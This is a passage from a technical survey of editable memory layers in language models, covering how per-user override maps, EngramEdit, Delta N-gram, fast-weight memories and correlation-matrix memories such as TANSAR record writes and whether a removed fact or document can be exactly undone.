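Removing a user's whole map leaves exactly the table that would exist if the system had never stored that user's facts, because the pretrained rows are intact and the program computed every other user's map independently. This guarantee doesn't cover the other part of Li's design, a LoRA adapter that all users share. Li trained the adapter on ten users' facts to improve the model's answers to indirect questions, such as where a user should go for a check-up. If one of those ten asked for removal, the operator would have to retrain the adapter as well as delete the map.

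### Effects on unrelated text

Li compared override maps with the more common method of training a separate LoRA adapter for each user. Using 20 users and the largest of the four models, Li measured prediction error on about 262,000 tokens of text unrelated to the users' facts. The unmodified model's error was 0.73 bits per byte. A user's adapter raised it by 1.784 on average, while an override map raised it by 0.00005. Two further runs gave similar results.

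The small figure for the maps is expected from the design, since unrelated text seldom contains a trigger. For the same reason, it is little guide to the effect on text that does contain one. In a closer test of 16 facts, Li found a change at the trigger and at no other position in the test sentences. In longer texts the effect can spread, because the model's later tokens depend on earlier ones.

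The adapters' large error is also partly due to the small model used in the test. When Li trained per-user adapters on four larger, instruction-tuned models, answers to indirect questions got worse for at most 20 percent of users, versus 85 percent on the small model.

### Do users' rows overlap?

The hash functions use only the tokens, so two users who both complete "My doctor's name is Dr." write to the same 16 rows. Li describes the rows of different users as never overlapping, but acknowledges elsewhere in the paper that when triggers match, the last write replaces any earlier ones.

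Li argues that overlaps are rare, citing a test with 100 simulated users, each with 30 facts. Any two users shared only 4.5 percent of the addresses of words that distinguish them, such as "Patel", "Portland" and "1991". However, these words seem to be answers, and the system writes to the rows of the triggers. Users of one assistant are likely to state many of the same kinds of facts in similar words, so their triggers may overlap more.

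Two other results in the paper show more clearly what happens when triggers match. Li loaded several sets of facts into one table and measured how often the model recalled the first user's facts. Recall was almost unchanged at 64 percent after Li added two sets about companies, which had different triggers. It fell to 8 percent after Li added a second user's facts with the same triggers, while recall of the second user's facts was 67 percent. In a separate test with all users' rows in the table at once, 46 percent of the probes for leaks returned another user's fact.

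Li also tried mixing a user number into the hash so that the same trigger would lead to different rows for each user. This nearly eliminated the leaks, but the model had never trained with the new addresses, and recall was at most 46 percent with 30 facts per user. Li used separate maps instead. The server loads one map at a time, which keeps users' facts apart only if the server restores the table correctly after every request. With separate maps, 7 of 114 probes still matched another user's fact, which Li attributes to coincidences such as two users having the same favourite spice.

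A log for such a system must identify the user as well as the row. If an operator combined several users' facts in one table, the order of writes would also matter. If two users' facts had the same trigger, the operator removing the later fact would have to restore the earlier user's value, because restoring the pretrained value would erase both facts.

### Removing one fact from a user's map

Li doesn't test removing a single fact. The simplest approach would be to delete the fact's rows from the map, so that the model reads the pretrained values again. This would damage any other fact that shares one of those rows. If the facts were optimised jointly, the remaining rows would also keep values that the program had adjusted to work alongside the deleted fact.

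The operator can avoid both problems by computing a new map from the remaining facts. At 0.44 seconds per fact, this takes about 44 seconds for a user with 100 facts. Replaying can take a great deal of compute for an ordinary model, but it takes little here because each map starts from the same unchanged table. However, the operator must have kept the facts as text, because they can't be read directly from the values in the map.

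### How EngramEdit solves for a whole batch

In *EngramEdit*, Cai, Wei and colleagues make changes for every user to facts that a model has already learned. They worked with LongCat-Flash-Lite, whose hashed tables cover n-grams of two, three and four tokens. They store each change under the exact n-gram and leave the hashed tables unchanged, so two edits affect each other's stored changes only if they use the same n-gram.

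One test edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The model first writes four more phrasings of the statement, because different words before her name produce different n-grams. The program then looks for a vector that, when added to the memory's output at the last token of her name, makes the model answer "English" in all five phrasings. It then divides this vector among the n-grams that the model looks up at that position in the five phrasings.

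The last step handles all 100 edits in a batch together. The mapping matrix A has a row for each phrasing and a column for each n-gram, with a 1 where the phrasing reads the n-gram and a 0 elsewhere. The matrix B contains the required changes, and U contains the unknown updates, one for each n-gram. The program chooses the U that minimises:

‖AU − B‖² + Σⱼ λⱼ‖uⱼ‖²

The first term measures how far the updates miss the required changes. The second penalises large updates, with a higher penalty λⱼ for short or common n-grams, which unrelated texts are more likely to read. The solution is:

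U = (AᵀA + Λ)⁻¹AᵀB

where Λ is the matrix with the penalties on its diagonal. The formula assumes that the memory adds up its vectors. Cai and colleagues derive an approximate version for tables with a gate, such as Engram's, but their experiments cover only LongCat-Flash-Lite.

They made 2,000 edits in batches of 100 on each of two sets of facts, CounterFact and ZsRE. The table gives the CounterFact scores. An edit counts as successful if the model assigns a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one. An unrelated fact counts as preserved if the model still assigns the higher probability to the original answer.

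| Method | Edited statements | New phrasings | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 9.5% | 11.2% | 86.8% |
| MoEEdit, which changes expert weights | 99.1% | 67.1% | 63.5% |
| Gradient training of the same kind of n-gram vectors | 99.0% | 59.1% | 85.2% |
| EngramEdit | 99.5% | 97.0% | 85.2% |

On ZsRE, where the test compares the model's predicted tokens with the correct answer, EngramEdit scored 97.3 percent on edited questions and 93.7 percent on new phrasings of them. Accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 41.6 to 38.3 percent. A third set of tests used questions that combine several edited facts. When the model reasoned step by step, it answered 37 percent of two-fact questions and 15 percent of four-fact questions correctly, much higher than with the other methods.

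Without the generated phrasings, success on new wordings in CounterFact fell from 97.0 to 75.0 percent. Gao and colleagues report that ENGRAFT, a method by a developer known as fulvian, also trains on several forms of each fact, including statements and questions. Here too, the log should include the generated texts, because they determine which n-grams change.

### Two edits that share a row

Suppose two edits each need a total change of 1. Edit 1 reads rows a and s, edit 2 reads rows s and b, and the penalties are equal and negligible. The mapping matrix and the required changes are then:

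A = [1 1 0; 0 1 1], B = [1; 1]

Many updates would satisfy both edits, such as 1 on each outer row and 0 on the shared row. The program uses the update with the smallest sum of squares, which is 1/3 on each outer row and 2/3 on the shared row. The first line of the table below shows this update, and the other lines show three attempts to remove edit 1.

| State | Row a | Row s (shared) | Row b | Total for edit 1 | Total for edit 2 |
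|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After both edits | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Restore a and s | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Restore only a | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Solve again without edit 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Restoring both rows that edit 1 used leaves edit 2 with a third of the change it needs, while restoring only edit 1's private row leaves two thirds of edit 1 in place. Subtracting the logged changes gives the same results, since the table holds nothing else. The last line shows the counterfactual. To reach it, the operator must change row b, which a search for the rows that edit 1 used would miss because edit 1 never read it.

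The log therefore needs one entry for the whole batch. To remove one fact, the operator needs the batch's mapping matrix, required changes and penalties as well as the old values. The example also shows that asking the model about a removed fact is a poor test of removal. Even if the batch had never included edit 1, that edit's statement would still receive half of its former change, because edit 2 put that change on the row they share.

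### How often edits share n-grams

The problem affects only edits that share n-grams, directly or through a chain of other edits. Cai and colleagues prove that the joint solution splits exactly into separate solutions for groups with no n-gram in common. So after removing a fact, an operator would need to re-solve only the group that contained it.

Most groups in the data consist of a single fact. After a longer run of 5,000 edits, only 285 of the 22,778 updated n-grams were shared by more than one fact, and 91 percent of facts had no shared n-grams. The facts that did share n-grams were much less reliable, accounting for 48 of the 49 edits that failed on their own statements. An operator could use the mapping matrix to find such facts before writing them and record them in a separate log entry.

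EngramEdit would need to store each batch's vectors separately to work as a log. It keeps a single running total for each n-gram, so if two batches update the same n-gram, the stored vector no longer shows how much each contributed. Separate storage would take hardly any more space, because so few n-grams are shared. The vectors for 2,000 edits, which updated 9,253 n-grams, take up about 57 MB at two bytes per number.

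Removing a fact from batch 3 could also alter the correct values for batches 4 to 20, because the program computes each batch's required changes on a model that already contains the earlier edits. As with sparse memory finetuning, an operator can look for later steps that read a changed slot. There should be far fewer of them here, since each fact updates only four or five n-grams. The read sets must cover all the texts the program used to compute the required changes, including the short passages it placed before each phrasing.

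### Tracing an error to an edit

Cai and colleagues tested whether the updates recorded for a fact are the ones the model uses. For each fact, they temporarily disabled its updates, which averaged about 4.7 vectors. The model had favoured the new answer on 5,850 prompts, and it stopped doing so on 5,228 of them. Disabling the same number of unrelated updates did not change its preference on any of them. A write log makes this kind of temporary restoration test possible. The test measured only the effect on the fact in question, not on other facts that shared its vectors.

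They also checked for side effects on 17,534 prompts about unrelated facts that the model had answered correctly before editing. After 2,000 edits, the model got 567 of them wrong, and in 92 percent of these cases it had read at least one updated n-gram. When it read none, it got only 0.28 percent of prompts wrong. These figures imply that the model read an updated n-gram on roughly 1,800 prompts and got about three in ten of those wrong.

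By comparing read sets with the write log, an operator could narrow the search to about a tenth of the prompts, and that tenth would contain 92 percent of the new errors. The operator would have to search the whole log, because in 80 percent of the errors the unrelated prompt read updates only from edits other than the one CounterFact pairs it with.

The finding doesn't show which update caused a given error, or that any update did. The model still answered correctly on about seven in ten of the prompts where it read an updated n-gram, so reading one is weak evidence that the update caused a particular error. Cai and colleagues describe the result as an association, and they didn't disable updates one at a time to see which errors disappeared. The 44 errors on prompts where the model read no update may come from small rounding differences between runs, which can reverse the order of two answers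 with nearly equal probability. Some of the errors on prompts where it did read an update probably have the same cause.

In a system that writes directly to hashed rows, collisions would oblige the operator to compare row numbers instead of phrases.

### Choosing rows before writing

An operator can also avoid some side effects of a write, because the rows each prompt reads from an n-gram table are known in advance. Gao and colleagues did this with the pretrained tables of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The prompt "The chemical symbol for gold is" reads 96 rows, 16 of which four other prompts also read. The researchers wrote only to the remaining 80. The probability of "Au" as the next token rose from 22 to 51 percent, and the model's predictions for the four other prompts didn't change. Because the researchers chose the rows to avoid affecting those four prompts, the result confirms the address calculation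 but doesn't show how the write affected other texts.

In a larger experiment on the same model, they wrote 132 answers one at a time and restored the table after each. After every write, the model ranked the first token of the intended answer highest, although 39 of those tokens had already ranked first. These trials show that someone can write to a released model's table and put the old values back. No two writes were in the table together, so the trials did not test how well restoring would work after other writes had followed.

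## Delta N-gram: undoing writes kept in a separate patch

*Delta N-gram* (Wu, 2026) describes a system for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next that accumulates writes while the model is in use. The system leaves the pretrained table unchanged and stores all writes in a patch, a separate set of values that the model adds to the table's rows when it reads them. Deleting the whole patch restores the original model. Removing one document's contribution to the patch is harder. Wu doesn't test this, but the update rule is simple enough to work out what removal would require.

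### Writing with forward passes only

*Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026), an earlier paper by the same author, trained the table's rows directly with Adam. This disturbed the model less than LoRA did. On unrelated prompts, the model's hidden states shifted by 26 percent of their size for mathematics and 15 percent for code, compared with 64 to 97 percent and 35 to 39 percent with LoRA. But every write needed a backward pass through the network and overwrote the pretrained values, so an operator could undo it only with a copy of the table.

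Delta N-gram replaces the table T⁰ with the sum T⁰ + Δ, where Δ is the patch. For each token the model reads 16 rows of 160 numbers, eight for the last two tokens and eight for the last three. If nobody has written to a row, its part of Δ is zero and the model reads the pretrained values.

To store a text, the system splits it into blocks of up to 512 tokens and runs the frozen model over each block. A network called the writer, with 4.1 million parameters, then proposes a change to every row that each token addresses. Its inputs are the model's hidden state at that token, the average state over the next four tokens, a summary of the block, and a label for the hash function. It outputs a target value v for the row and a gate β, between 0 and 1, that sets how far the row moves towards v. The gate also depends on the row's current patch, its distance from the target, and the number of blocks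 that have already written to the row.

Wu trained the writer in advance on 100 million tokens of ordinary text so that what it stored from the early blocks of a document helped the model predict the later ones. The writer has two versions. With the plain writer, the model reads only the original table while it processes new text. With the delta writer, it also reads the patch, so earlier writes can influence what the system stores next.

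### The update rule

When a phrase occurs several times in a block, several proposals address the same row. The system averages them. For row j:

wⱼ = (1/nⱼ) Σ βₐ

Aⱼ = (1/nⱼ) Σ βₐvₐ

new Δⱼ = (1 − wⱼ)Δⱼ + Aⱼ

Here nⱼ is the number of proposals for the row, and the sums run over those proposals, indexed by a. The update weight wⱼ is the fraction of the old patch that the write replaces, and Aⱼ is the new content. Suppose a phrase occurs twice, with targets 3 and 5.5 and gates 0.6 and 0.4, and the row's patch starts at 0. Then wⱼ is 0.5 and Aⱼ is (1.8 + 2.2)/2 = 2, so the patch becomes 2. The gate-weighted average of the two targets is 4, so the write moves the patch halfway from 0 to that average.

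Averaging prevents a row from ever growing larger than the largest target. If the system summed the proposals instead, twenty with gates of 0.25 would give an update weight of 5. Each such write would multiply the old value by −4, so repeated writes would make it grow without limit.

For each written row, the system stores the address, the patch and a count of the blocks that wrote to it. This is a partial log, like the per-user override maps, because the count doesn't identify the documents. The server also compares a hash of the stored state before and after each request to confirm that answering a question has not changed the memory.

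Wu keeps the patch in 32-bit numbers and never merges it into the 16-bit table, because rounding would erase most of a change that is only about 1 percent of a row's size. Because the patch is calculated separately, the output doesn't match the unmodified model's bit for bit even when the patch is empty, so an auditor's baseline should be the same software running with an empty patch.

### What zeroing a row removes

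Wu proves that the plain writer has a property called row separability. For any set of rows, storing every write and setting those rows to zero at the end of a run gives the same final patch as discarding each write to those rows during the run, provided both runs start from an empty patch and process the same texts.

The proof traces the inputs to each update. The plain writer's targets depend only on the text and the original table, so they are the same in both runs. A row's gate depends only on the text and on that row's own patch and count. The chosen rows therefore cannot affect any other row, so the other rows have the same values at every block in both runs. The chosen rows are zero at the end of both runs.

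An operator can study any group of rows by zeroing them in a copy of the finished patch, without processing the texts again. Sparse memory finetuning doesn't guarantee this, because later batches may depend on the zeroed slots.

The result applies to rows, but a removal request usually concerns a document. A row for a common phrase contains contributions from many documents, and zeroing it deletes all of them. The two runs also leave different write counts in the chosen rows. The gate uses these counts, so the patches may diverge if the system keeps writing. Resetting the counts along with the values should prevent this. The result does not hold for the delta writer, because the model reads the patch while processing new text and a value in one row can change the targets for others.

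### Removing one document from a shared row

Suppose a row's patch is a single number that starts at 0, and each write has an update weight of 1/2. Document A has target 4 and moves the patch to 2. Document B then has target −2 and moves the patch back to 0. Without A, B would have moved the patch from 0 to −1.

| Way of removing A | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring the value before A | 0 | 0 |
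| Subtracting A's recorded change | 0 − 2 | −2 |
| Replaying B without A | ½ × 0 + ½ × (−2) | −1 |

As in the earlier single-slot example, only replaying gives the counterfactual value. Restoring leaves this row at 0, although its value still depends on A. Subtracting removes too much because B's write had halved A's contribution from 2 to 1.

If the log also recorded update weights, the operator could subtract A's remaining contribution instead of replaying the later writes. That contribution is A's original change multiplied by (1 − w) for each later write, where w is that write's update weight. Here it is 2 × ½ = 1, and subtracting it from 0 gives the correct −1. But this shortcut assumes that B would have had the same update weight without A. In the real system, the gate depends on the row's patch and count, both of which A changed. If B's weight without A had been 0.4, the correct value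 would be −0.8. Replaying avoids this error because it recomputes the gate.

Wu uses the same weight and targets to show that the final value of a row depends on when the patch's size is limited. If a limit of 1 is applied only at the end, the row ends at 0. If the limit is applied at every write, the row is held at 1 after A, and B then moves it to −½.

The gate can make an old document's effect on a row grow with later writes. With fixed weights of 1/2, the document's share of the row would fall below 0.1 percent after ten more writes, and an operator might ignore it. In an example Wu constructed, every later block contains two contradictory proposals, with targets of 1 and −1, and the gate gives more weight to the one closer to the row's current value. A row at exactly 0 stays there. A row that an earlier document moved to 0.1 goes to 0.149 at the next write and eventually settles near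 0.957. Removing that document would change the row by almost ten times its recorded change. Wu has not observed this in the actual model, but considers it most likely when new information contradicts old information in the same row.

### Replaying only some of the rows

The proof of row separability suggests a limited form of replay. Wu states that evaluating a size limit enforced at every write requires replaying only the limited rows. The extension to removing a document is an inference from the same reasoning, and nobody has tested it. If document A never wrote to a row, that row's history with the plain writer would have been identical without A. The operator would therefore have to correct only the rows that A touched:

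1. List the rows that A's text addresses.
2. Return their patches and counts to the values before A, or to zero if the log has no old values and the operator replays from the beginning.
3. Reapply the other documents' writes to those rows in their original order, computing the gates again.

In Delta N-gram, the set of suspect slots stays the same size however many documents follow, whereas in sparse memory finetuning it can grow with every affected step. This assumes that the patch has no time-based decay, as in Wu's main setting. An optional version shrinks every row slightly with each new block, so removing a block would also change how much other rows had decayed.

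The saving in computation may be smaller than the number of rows implies. To recompute the gates, the operator needs the model's hidden states for every later block that addresses one of A's rows. A document of any length contains common phrases such as "of the", so most later blocks probably do. The operator would have to run the large model over most of the later texts to correct a few thousand rows. Separate patches for each user would help, because the operator would only have to run the model over that user's later documents.

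To undo a write made by the delta writer, the operator would have to replay every later block in full. Even then, two replays of the same history could end a few percent apart, because ordinary GPU arithmetic introduces differences of about one part in a billion, and differences this small can grow. Wu started pairs of runs from patches that differed by as little as one part in a hundred million. Within two to four writes, the patches were 1.7 to 5.3 percent apart, and the gap then stopped growing. The probable cause is that the model sends each token to ten of 512 experts, and a tiny change can alter which experts receive it. The effect on the model's predictions stayed within the existing numerical noise, but an auditor could not demand an exact match.

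### Storing changes or storing text

A block of 512 tokens can change at most 512 × 16 = 8,192 rows. At 160 numbers per row and two bytes per number, the changes to those rows take up about 2.6 MB, compared with about 2 KB for the text itself.

| Kept for each block | Size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Text | about 2 KB | Replaying, by running the model again |
| Old values or changes | up to 2.6 MB | Restoring or subtracting |
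| Targets and the text's contribution to each gate | up to 6.8 MB | Replaying without running the large model |

The last line is an estimate based on the writer's design. The gate network's first layer has 256 units, so 256 numbers should capture everything the text contributes to a gate. Adding the target's 160 numbers gives 416 per proposal.

Repeated phrases make the real figures somewhat smaller. Wu reports that dialogues of 13,000 to 25,000 tokens produce patches of 78 to 145 MB at four bytes per number. If every token addressed 16 new rows, the patches would be 133 to 256 MB. A log of changes would fall between these two sizes, because it lists a row again whenever another block changes it. The text of such a dialogue is only about 50 to 100 KB.

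Keeping the text therefore takes far fewer resources, and it supports the only method that gives the counterfactual value. But the operator has to retain users' documents for as long as someone might request a removal. The operator can delete document A once its rows have been corrected, but must keep the documents that followed it in case another removal requires them.

Replaying from text is also exact only if the server batches the texts as it did originally. When Wu processed the same text in a different batch layout, the inputs to the writer changed by a median of 7.6 percent. With the same layout, repeated runs of the plain writer agreed to within one part in a hundred million. A busy server forms batches according to traffic, so the log would need to record each batch's layout, and the operator would have to reproduce it.

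Patch values also vary with hardware and software. Wu stored the same examples on two systems with different GPUs and software. The plain writer's final patches differed by 6.3 percent and the delta writer's by 4.2 percent, while the addresses and counts agreed exactly. An auditor with other equipment could confirm which rows a document changed but check the values only approximately. These differences may have little practical effect. In a test on news articles, changing the batch layout altered the benefit of the memory by at most 0.0013 nats per token.

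### How much the model learns from its patch

The longest test had seven tasks, each requiring the model to produce the correct inflected form of a word in a different language. Wu stored 5,000 examples per task in a single patch, one at a time, for a total of 35,000 writes. Both writers completed the sequence without numerical failure, but the model learned very little from them compared with the earlier gradient training of the same table.

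| Measure | Plain writer | Delta writer | Gradient training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct test answers after all seven tasks, out of 448 | 125 | 129 | 255 |
| Change in correct answers from storing each task's examples | −12 | −7 | not reported |
| Stored examples answered correctly, out of 448 | 103 | 112 | not reported |
| Later change in accuracy on the first six tasks, in points | −0.26 | −0.52 | −7.29 |

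The model had learned little that it could lose, so the small losses in the last row are less impressive than they look. The 35,000 writes are good evidence that the update rule keeps the patch within bounds, but they do little to show that a model can accumulate knowledge this way.

The writer did better on text like its training data. Wu stored a news report and measured how well the model predicted a later report on the same event. Averaged over 64 events, the plain writer's memory reduced prediction error by 0.068 nats per token, which makes each correct token about 7 percent more probable. Storing a report on a different event gave nearly two thirds of that benefit. The remaining 0.024 nats depended on storing the right report, and this part fell to 0.013 after the system stored 16 unrelated articles.

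The delta writer failed a test on long dialogues. The model replied "No information available" to all 1,540 questions, whether the patch contained the right dialogue, another one or nothing. With the dialogue in its prompt, the same model scored 57 out of 100. According to Wu, this probably happened because the first token of every answer reads 16 rows that belong to the chat format, and nothing from the dialogue had been written to them. The writer had learned to store information where the same phrase would retrieve it, which helps little when a question is worded differently.

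An earlier prototype with 0.6 billion parameters suggests that the training method is partly responsible. After Wu trained its writer on questions and answers, the model answered all 16 test questions about a first fact, both before and after a second write. Gradient training of the same table preserved only two to four of the 16 answers. But when Wu rephrased the questions, the model got two right, no more than with an empty memory.

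These failures also mean that asking the model questions can't confirm a removal, since it often can't answer even with the document in its patch. All the results come from a single training run, so another writer might behave differently.

The prototype includes one direct test of restoring rows after a later write. At an earlier stage of training, a second write made the model lose two of its 16 old answers. Wu then reset the ten rows for the question's wording to their values before that write. Both old answers came back, but the number of correct new answers fell from 12 to 2. Both sets of facts used the same ten rows, so restoring them for the old facts damaged the new ones.

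### Eight rows with 35,000 writes each

Rows that many documents share also caused most of the early disturbance on unrelated mathematics prompts. Wu measured the disturbance as drift, the change in the model's hidden states relative to their size with an empty patch. After the seven language tasks, the plain writer's drift at layer 2, where the model reads the table, was 188 percent.

All 128 mathematics prompts ended with "Solution:" followed by a new line, and every language example contained "Input:" followed by a new line, so the colon and new line addressed the same eight two-token rows in the prompts and the examples. Each of these rows had received 35,000 writes, and its patch had grown to between 4 and 12 times the size of the pretrained row. The eight rows for the full three-token ending of the mathematics prompts had received no writes.

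When Wu zeroed the eight shared rows, layer-2 drift fell from 188 to 2.9 percent. Across both writers and all stages of the test, the reduction was 98.1 to 98.7 percent. Final-layer output drift fell less, from 41.8 to 18.8 percent for the plain writer, because other rows also contributed to it. Row separability guarantees that zeroing the plain writer's rows yields the patch the system would have produced if it had never written to them, whereas zeroing the delta writer's rows only alters the final state.

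The rows also reduced the plain writer's prediction error on the mathematics answers, which was 0.846 nats with them and 0.904 with an empty patch. Zeroing them raised the error to 0.902, so an operator who treated the drift as damage and removed the rows would lose almost the entire benefit. Wu proposes limiting each row's patch to a fixed multiple of its pretrained size, but has not tested how much of the benefit would remain.

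These rows are the worst case for a write log because a search for any of them would return all 35,000 examples. Removing the first example by replay would require recomputing 34,999 later writes to each row. The final values might hardly change, since the rows reached roughly their final size during the first task and the combined patch changed by only 8.8 percent over the next six tasks.

### Layers that write at every chunk or token

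Some experimental models write to their memory as part of ordinary processing, without a separate decision to store a document. The layer in *Fast-weight Product Key Memory*, from Sakana AI, does this after every 512-token chunk. It takes a gradient step that makes the slots it has just read return a better prediction of the next token's value. With eight slots per token, a chunk can change 4,096 slots of 512 numbers, or 8.4 MB at four bytes per number. The log for one layer could outgrow the memory itself after 64 chunks, or about 33,000 tokens.

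The layer also updates its keys after each chunk, so the same text may select different slots later. A log would have to include the key changes, because without them nobody could reconstruct an old read set. The updates also can't be separated as they can with the plain writer, because each slot's update depends on what the other selected slots returned.

The researchers built something close to a provenance record for this memory. They hid several six-digit numbers in a long text and asked the model for one of them. For every slot the model read while answering, they displayed the token and surrounding words most recently stored there. Most of the displayed text came from the sentence containing the right number, though some came from other numbers or unrelated text. The display covers only the latest write to each slot, which may still contain traces of earlier writes that a full log would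 list.

*Sparse Delta Memory* (Cabannes, Mazaré and colleagues, 2026) goes further and writes at every token. In each of its parallel sections, called heads, the layer selects 64 slots and shrinks their contents slightly. It then computes the slots' combined output and adds part of the difference between that output and the new value. In the 8-billion-parameter model, logging the old values would take about 0.5 MB per token for each such layer, so the log would exceed the layer's 1.8 GB memory after 3,600 tokens.

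Their program already keeps such a log briefly during training. Training requires the memory's state at earlier points in the text, and storing full copies for a sequence of 16,384 tokens would take 226 GB per layer. The program instead records the sparse updates and reverses them one by one, which takes 8 GB. Cabannes and colleagues adopted the method from *Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes* (Rae, Hunt and colleagues, 2016). For a memory of 64,000 slots and a sequence of 100 steps, the 2016 system needed 7.8 MB, while a design that copied the whole memory at each step needed 29 GB.

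Reversing updates from the end restores earlier memory states exactly if the program stores the old values exactly. For very long texts, Cabannes and colleagues recommend compressing the saved data to eight or four bits per number, which made the recovered states approximate but did not noticeably harm training. To remove one sentence from the middle of a conversation, an operator would have to restore the memory to its state before that sentence and process the later text again. The later tokens may select different slots when the sentence is missing, so the operator can't just reapply their logged changes. For most purposes, the conversation's text and an occasional copy of the memory would make a more practical log than a record of every write.

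## TANSAR and other additive memories: removing an entry exactly

In Delta N-gram, subtracting a document's recorded change can give the wrong value because later writes have shrunk that change. An older kind of memory avoids this problem because its writes only add. In *Correlation Matrix Memories*, Kohonen (1972) proposed storing many key-value pairs in a single matrix. Each entry spreads over the whole matrix instead of occupying its own slot, but an operator who knows an entry's key and value can still remove it exactly.

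### A matrix with one term per entry

To store an entry, the program multiplies every number in its key k by every number in its value v. This gives a table of products, written kvᵀ, which the program adds to the matrix C:

C = k₁v₁ᵀ + k₂v₂ᵀ + … + kₙvₙᵀ

To read the memory, the program multiplies the matrix by a query q. The output has one term per entry, weighted by the inner product of the query and that entry's key:

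Cᵀq = (q·k₁)v₁ + (q·k₂)v₂ + … + (q·kₙ)vₙ

If every key has length 1 and all keys are at right angles to each other, a query with k₁ returns exactly v₁. Otherwise the output also contains parts of other values, which Kohonen calls crosstalk.

Suppose entry 1 has the key (1, 0) and the value (2, 1), and entry 2 has the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value (5, 10). Then:

k₁v₁ᵀ = [2 1; 0 0], k₂v₂ᵀ = [3 6; 4 8], C = [5 7; 4 8]

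A query with entry 2's key returns (6.2, 10.6), which is entry 2's value plus 0.6 times entry 1's. Subtracting entry 1's contribution, [2 1; 0 0], from C leaves [3 6; 4 8], the matrix the program would have produced by storing only entry 2. The same query then returns (5, 10), which is entry 2's value. The result is the same whichever entry was stored first.

### When subtracting gives the counterfactual model

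Subtraction works here because the program computed entry 2's term without reading C. In general, subtracting a write's term gives the counterfactual model if each write's term depends only on its own data and on parts of the system that never change, and if the store only adds the terms.

Gradient training doesn't meet the first condition, because each step depends on the values that earlier steps produced. Two copies of a linear model that learn the same data in different orders end up with different weights. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) proves that if both copies then unlearn the same examples by gradient ascent, which reverses the direction of training, their outputs diverge exponentially fast. The same procedure therefore can't turn both copies into the model that retraining would produce.

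Exact deletion is also possible when a model's weights are computed from sums rather than being a sum themselves. Quan, Wu and Montana (2026, *Exact Federated Continual Unlearning for Ridge Heads on Frozen Foundation Models*) train only a small final layer on top of a frozen model, using ridge regression, a linear fit that penalises large weights. The best weights depend on the data only through two sums, so the server can delete an example by subtracting its contribution from both and solving for the weights again. They prove that in exact arithmetic this gives the same result as retraining on the remaining data, whatever the order of additions and deletions. In their experiments, the two results agreed to within one part in a billion. The method does not remove anything the frozen model learned from the deleted data.

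A small design choice can remove this property. *MeMo* (Zanzotto, Ruzzetti and colleagues, 2025) builds a language model entirely from correlation matrices. Its lower layers store codes for token sequences, and its last layer links sequences to the tokens that follow them. The program adds a sequence to a lower layer only if the layer doesn't already contain it. If two texts share a sentence, only the first text's write adds the sentence's codes, so subtracting that write would damage the memory of the second text. MeMo's forgetting operation subtracts from the last layer only, so the lower layers keep traces of the forgotten text.

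Rounding also causes small errors. Suppose a store keeps three significant digits and contains 0.264. Adding 100 gives 100.264, which rounds to 100, and subtracting 100 then leaves 0. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning*, show that such errors can build up over a series of deletions. The weights may match the server's stored sums exactly but still be too far from the retrained weights, so their method computes a guaranteed limit on that distance before each release. The method in *Machine Unlearning for Federated Socially Fair k-Means Clustering* (2026) avoids these errors by storing sums as integers. An operator with a complete list of entries could also recompute the sum from those that remain.

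### The records that TANSAR keeps

*TANSAR* (Abdulla, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) describes a correlation matrix memory designed to attach to a frozen language model. Alongside the matrix, the system keeps a registry with each entry's identifier, key, value and weight. It also keeps a graph that links facts that can be chained together, and a set of if-then rules.

Suppose an operator changes a library's closing time from five o'clock to six. The program computes a key from the text that addresses the fact, and takes the value from the language model's own output vector for the new answer. It then does the following:

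1. It adds the product of key and value to the matrix.
2. It enters the new fact in the registry.
3. It links the fact to related facts in the graph.
4. It adds a rule that excludes the old closing time, and logs this rule under the new edit.

The old entry stays in the matrix. To delete the edit, the program subtracts its recorded term, removes the edit from the registry and the graph, and withdraws the rules logged under it, so five o'clock becomes valid again.

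Abdulla and colleagues call the record of rules a provenance log, but it doesn't include the source document, the date or the approver. An operator would have to add these to the registry.

With 20,000 entries and a 2,048 by 4,096 matrix, the median edit took 13.6 milliseconds on an ordinary CPU, and the median deletion took 16.3. Updating the matrix took 13.4 milliseconds of each edit, so the record-keeping added little time. On a GPU, with 2,000 entries, an edit took 2.37 milliseconds and a deletion 1.28.

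The records take up more space than the memory they describe. A key and a value together contain 6,144 numbers. At four bytes per number, a registry of 20,000 entries needs about 490 MB, compared with 34 MB for the matrix.

### Deleting an edit that later edits built on

According to Abdulla and colleagues, deleting an edit returns the matrix, registry, graph and rules to their exact state before that edit. This is true of the most recent edit. If other edits have followed, the matrix is still correct, but judging by the published procedure, the other parts may not be.

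Suppose a second edit moves the closing time from six o'clock to seven, and the operator then deletes the first edit. The program withdraws the rule that excluded five o'clock, along with any rule that mentions the deleted entry, so five and seven o'clock are both valid. If the first edit had never happened, the second would have replaced five o'clock directly.

The graph has a similar weakness because the program rejects any link that would complete a loop. Suppose it stores that Ann's manager is Bob, that Bob's manager is Cara, and that Cara's mentor is Ann. It may reject the link from the third fact to the first. Deleting the second fact removes the loop, but the procedure doesn't restore the rejected link. The system then can't work out who manages Cara's mentor, although it could have if it had never stored the second fact.

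A deleted entry can still affect the remaining keys. Before making the keys, TANSAR subtracts the average of the stored texts' vectors from each vector, so an entry included in that average slightly changes every key made using that average.

Li (2026), in *Towards Version-aware Operations and Transaction Memories for Multi-layer MeMo*, proposes a log for MeMo that accounts for such dependence. To undo an edit that is isolated or the most recent, the program runs the edit's steps in reverse order with the signs flipped. If other edits depend on it, the program replays an exact log instead. If the memory keeps old and new versions side by side, the operator can switch to an earlier version. Li has not yet tested the design, but replaying the edits without the first would solve the library problem, because seven o'clock would then replace five.

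### What prevents contradictions

Abdulla and colleagues tested TANSAR on an artificial set of about 3,000 linked facts. They edited 450 of these and left the old versions in the matrix. They then asked 450 questions, each requiring two to four linked facts. When the memory declined to answer, a simulated language model, not a real one, answered from the unedited facts. An answer counted as a contradiction if it relied on a fact that an edit had replaced.

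The comparison included a modern Hopfield memory, which stores every key and value separately and weights them by softmax, much as a memory layer does.

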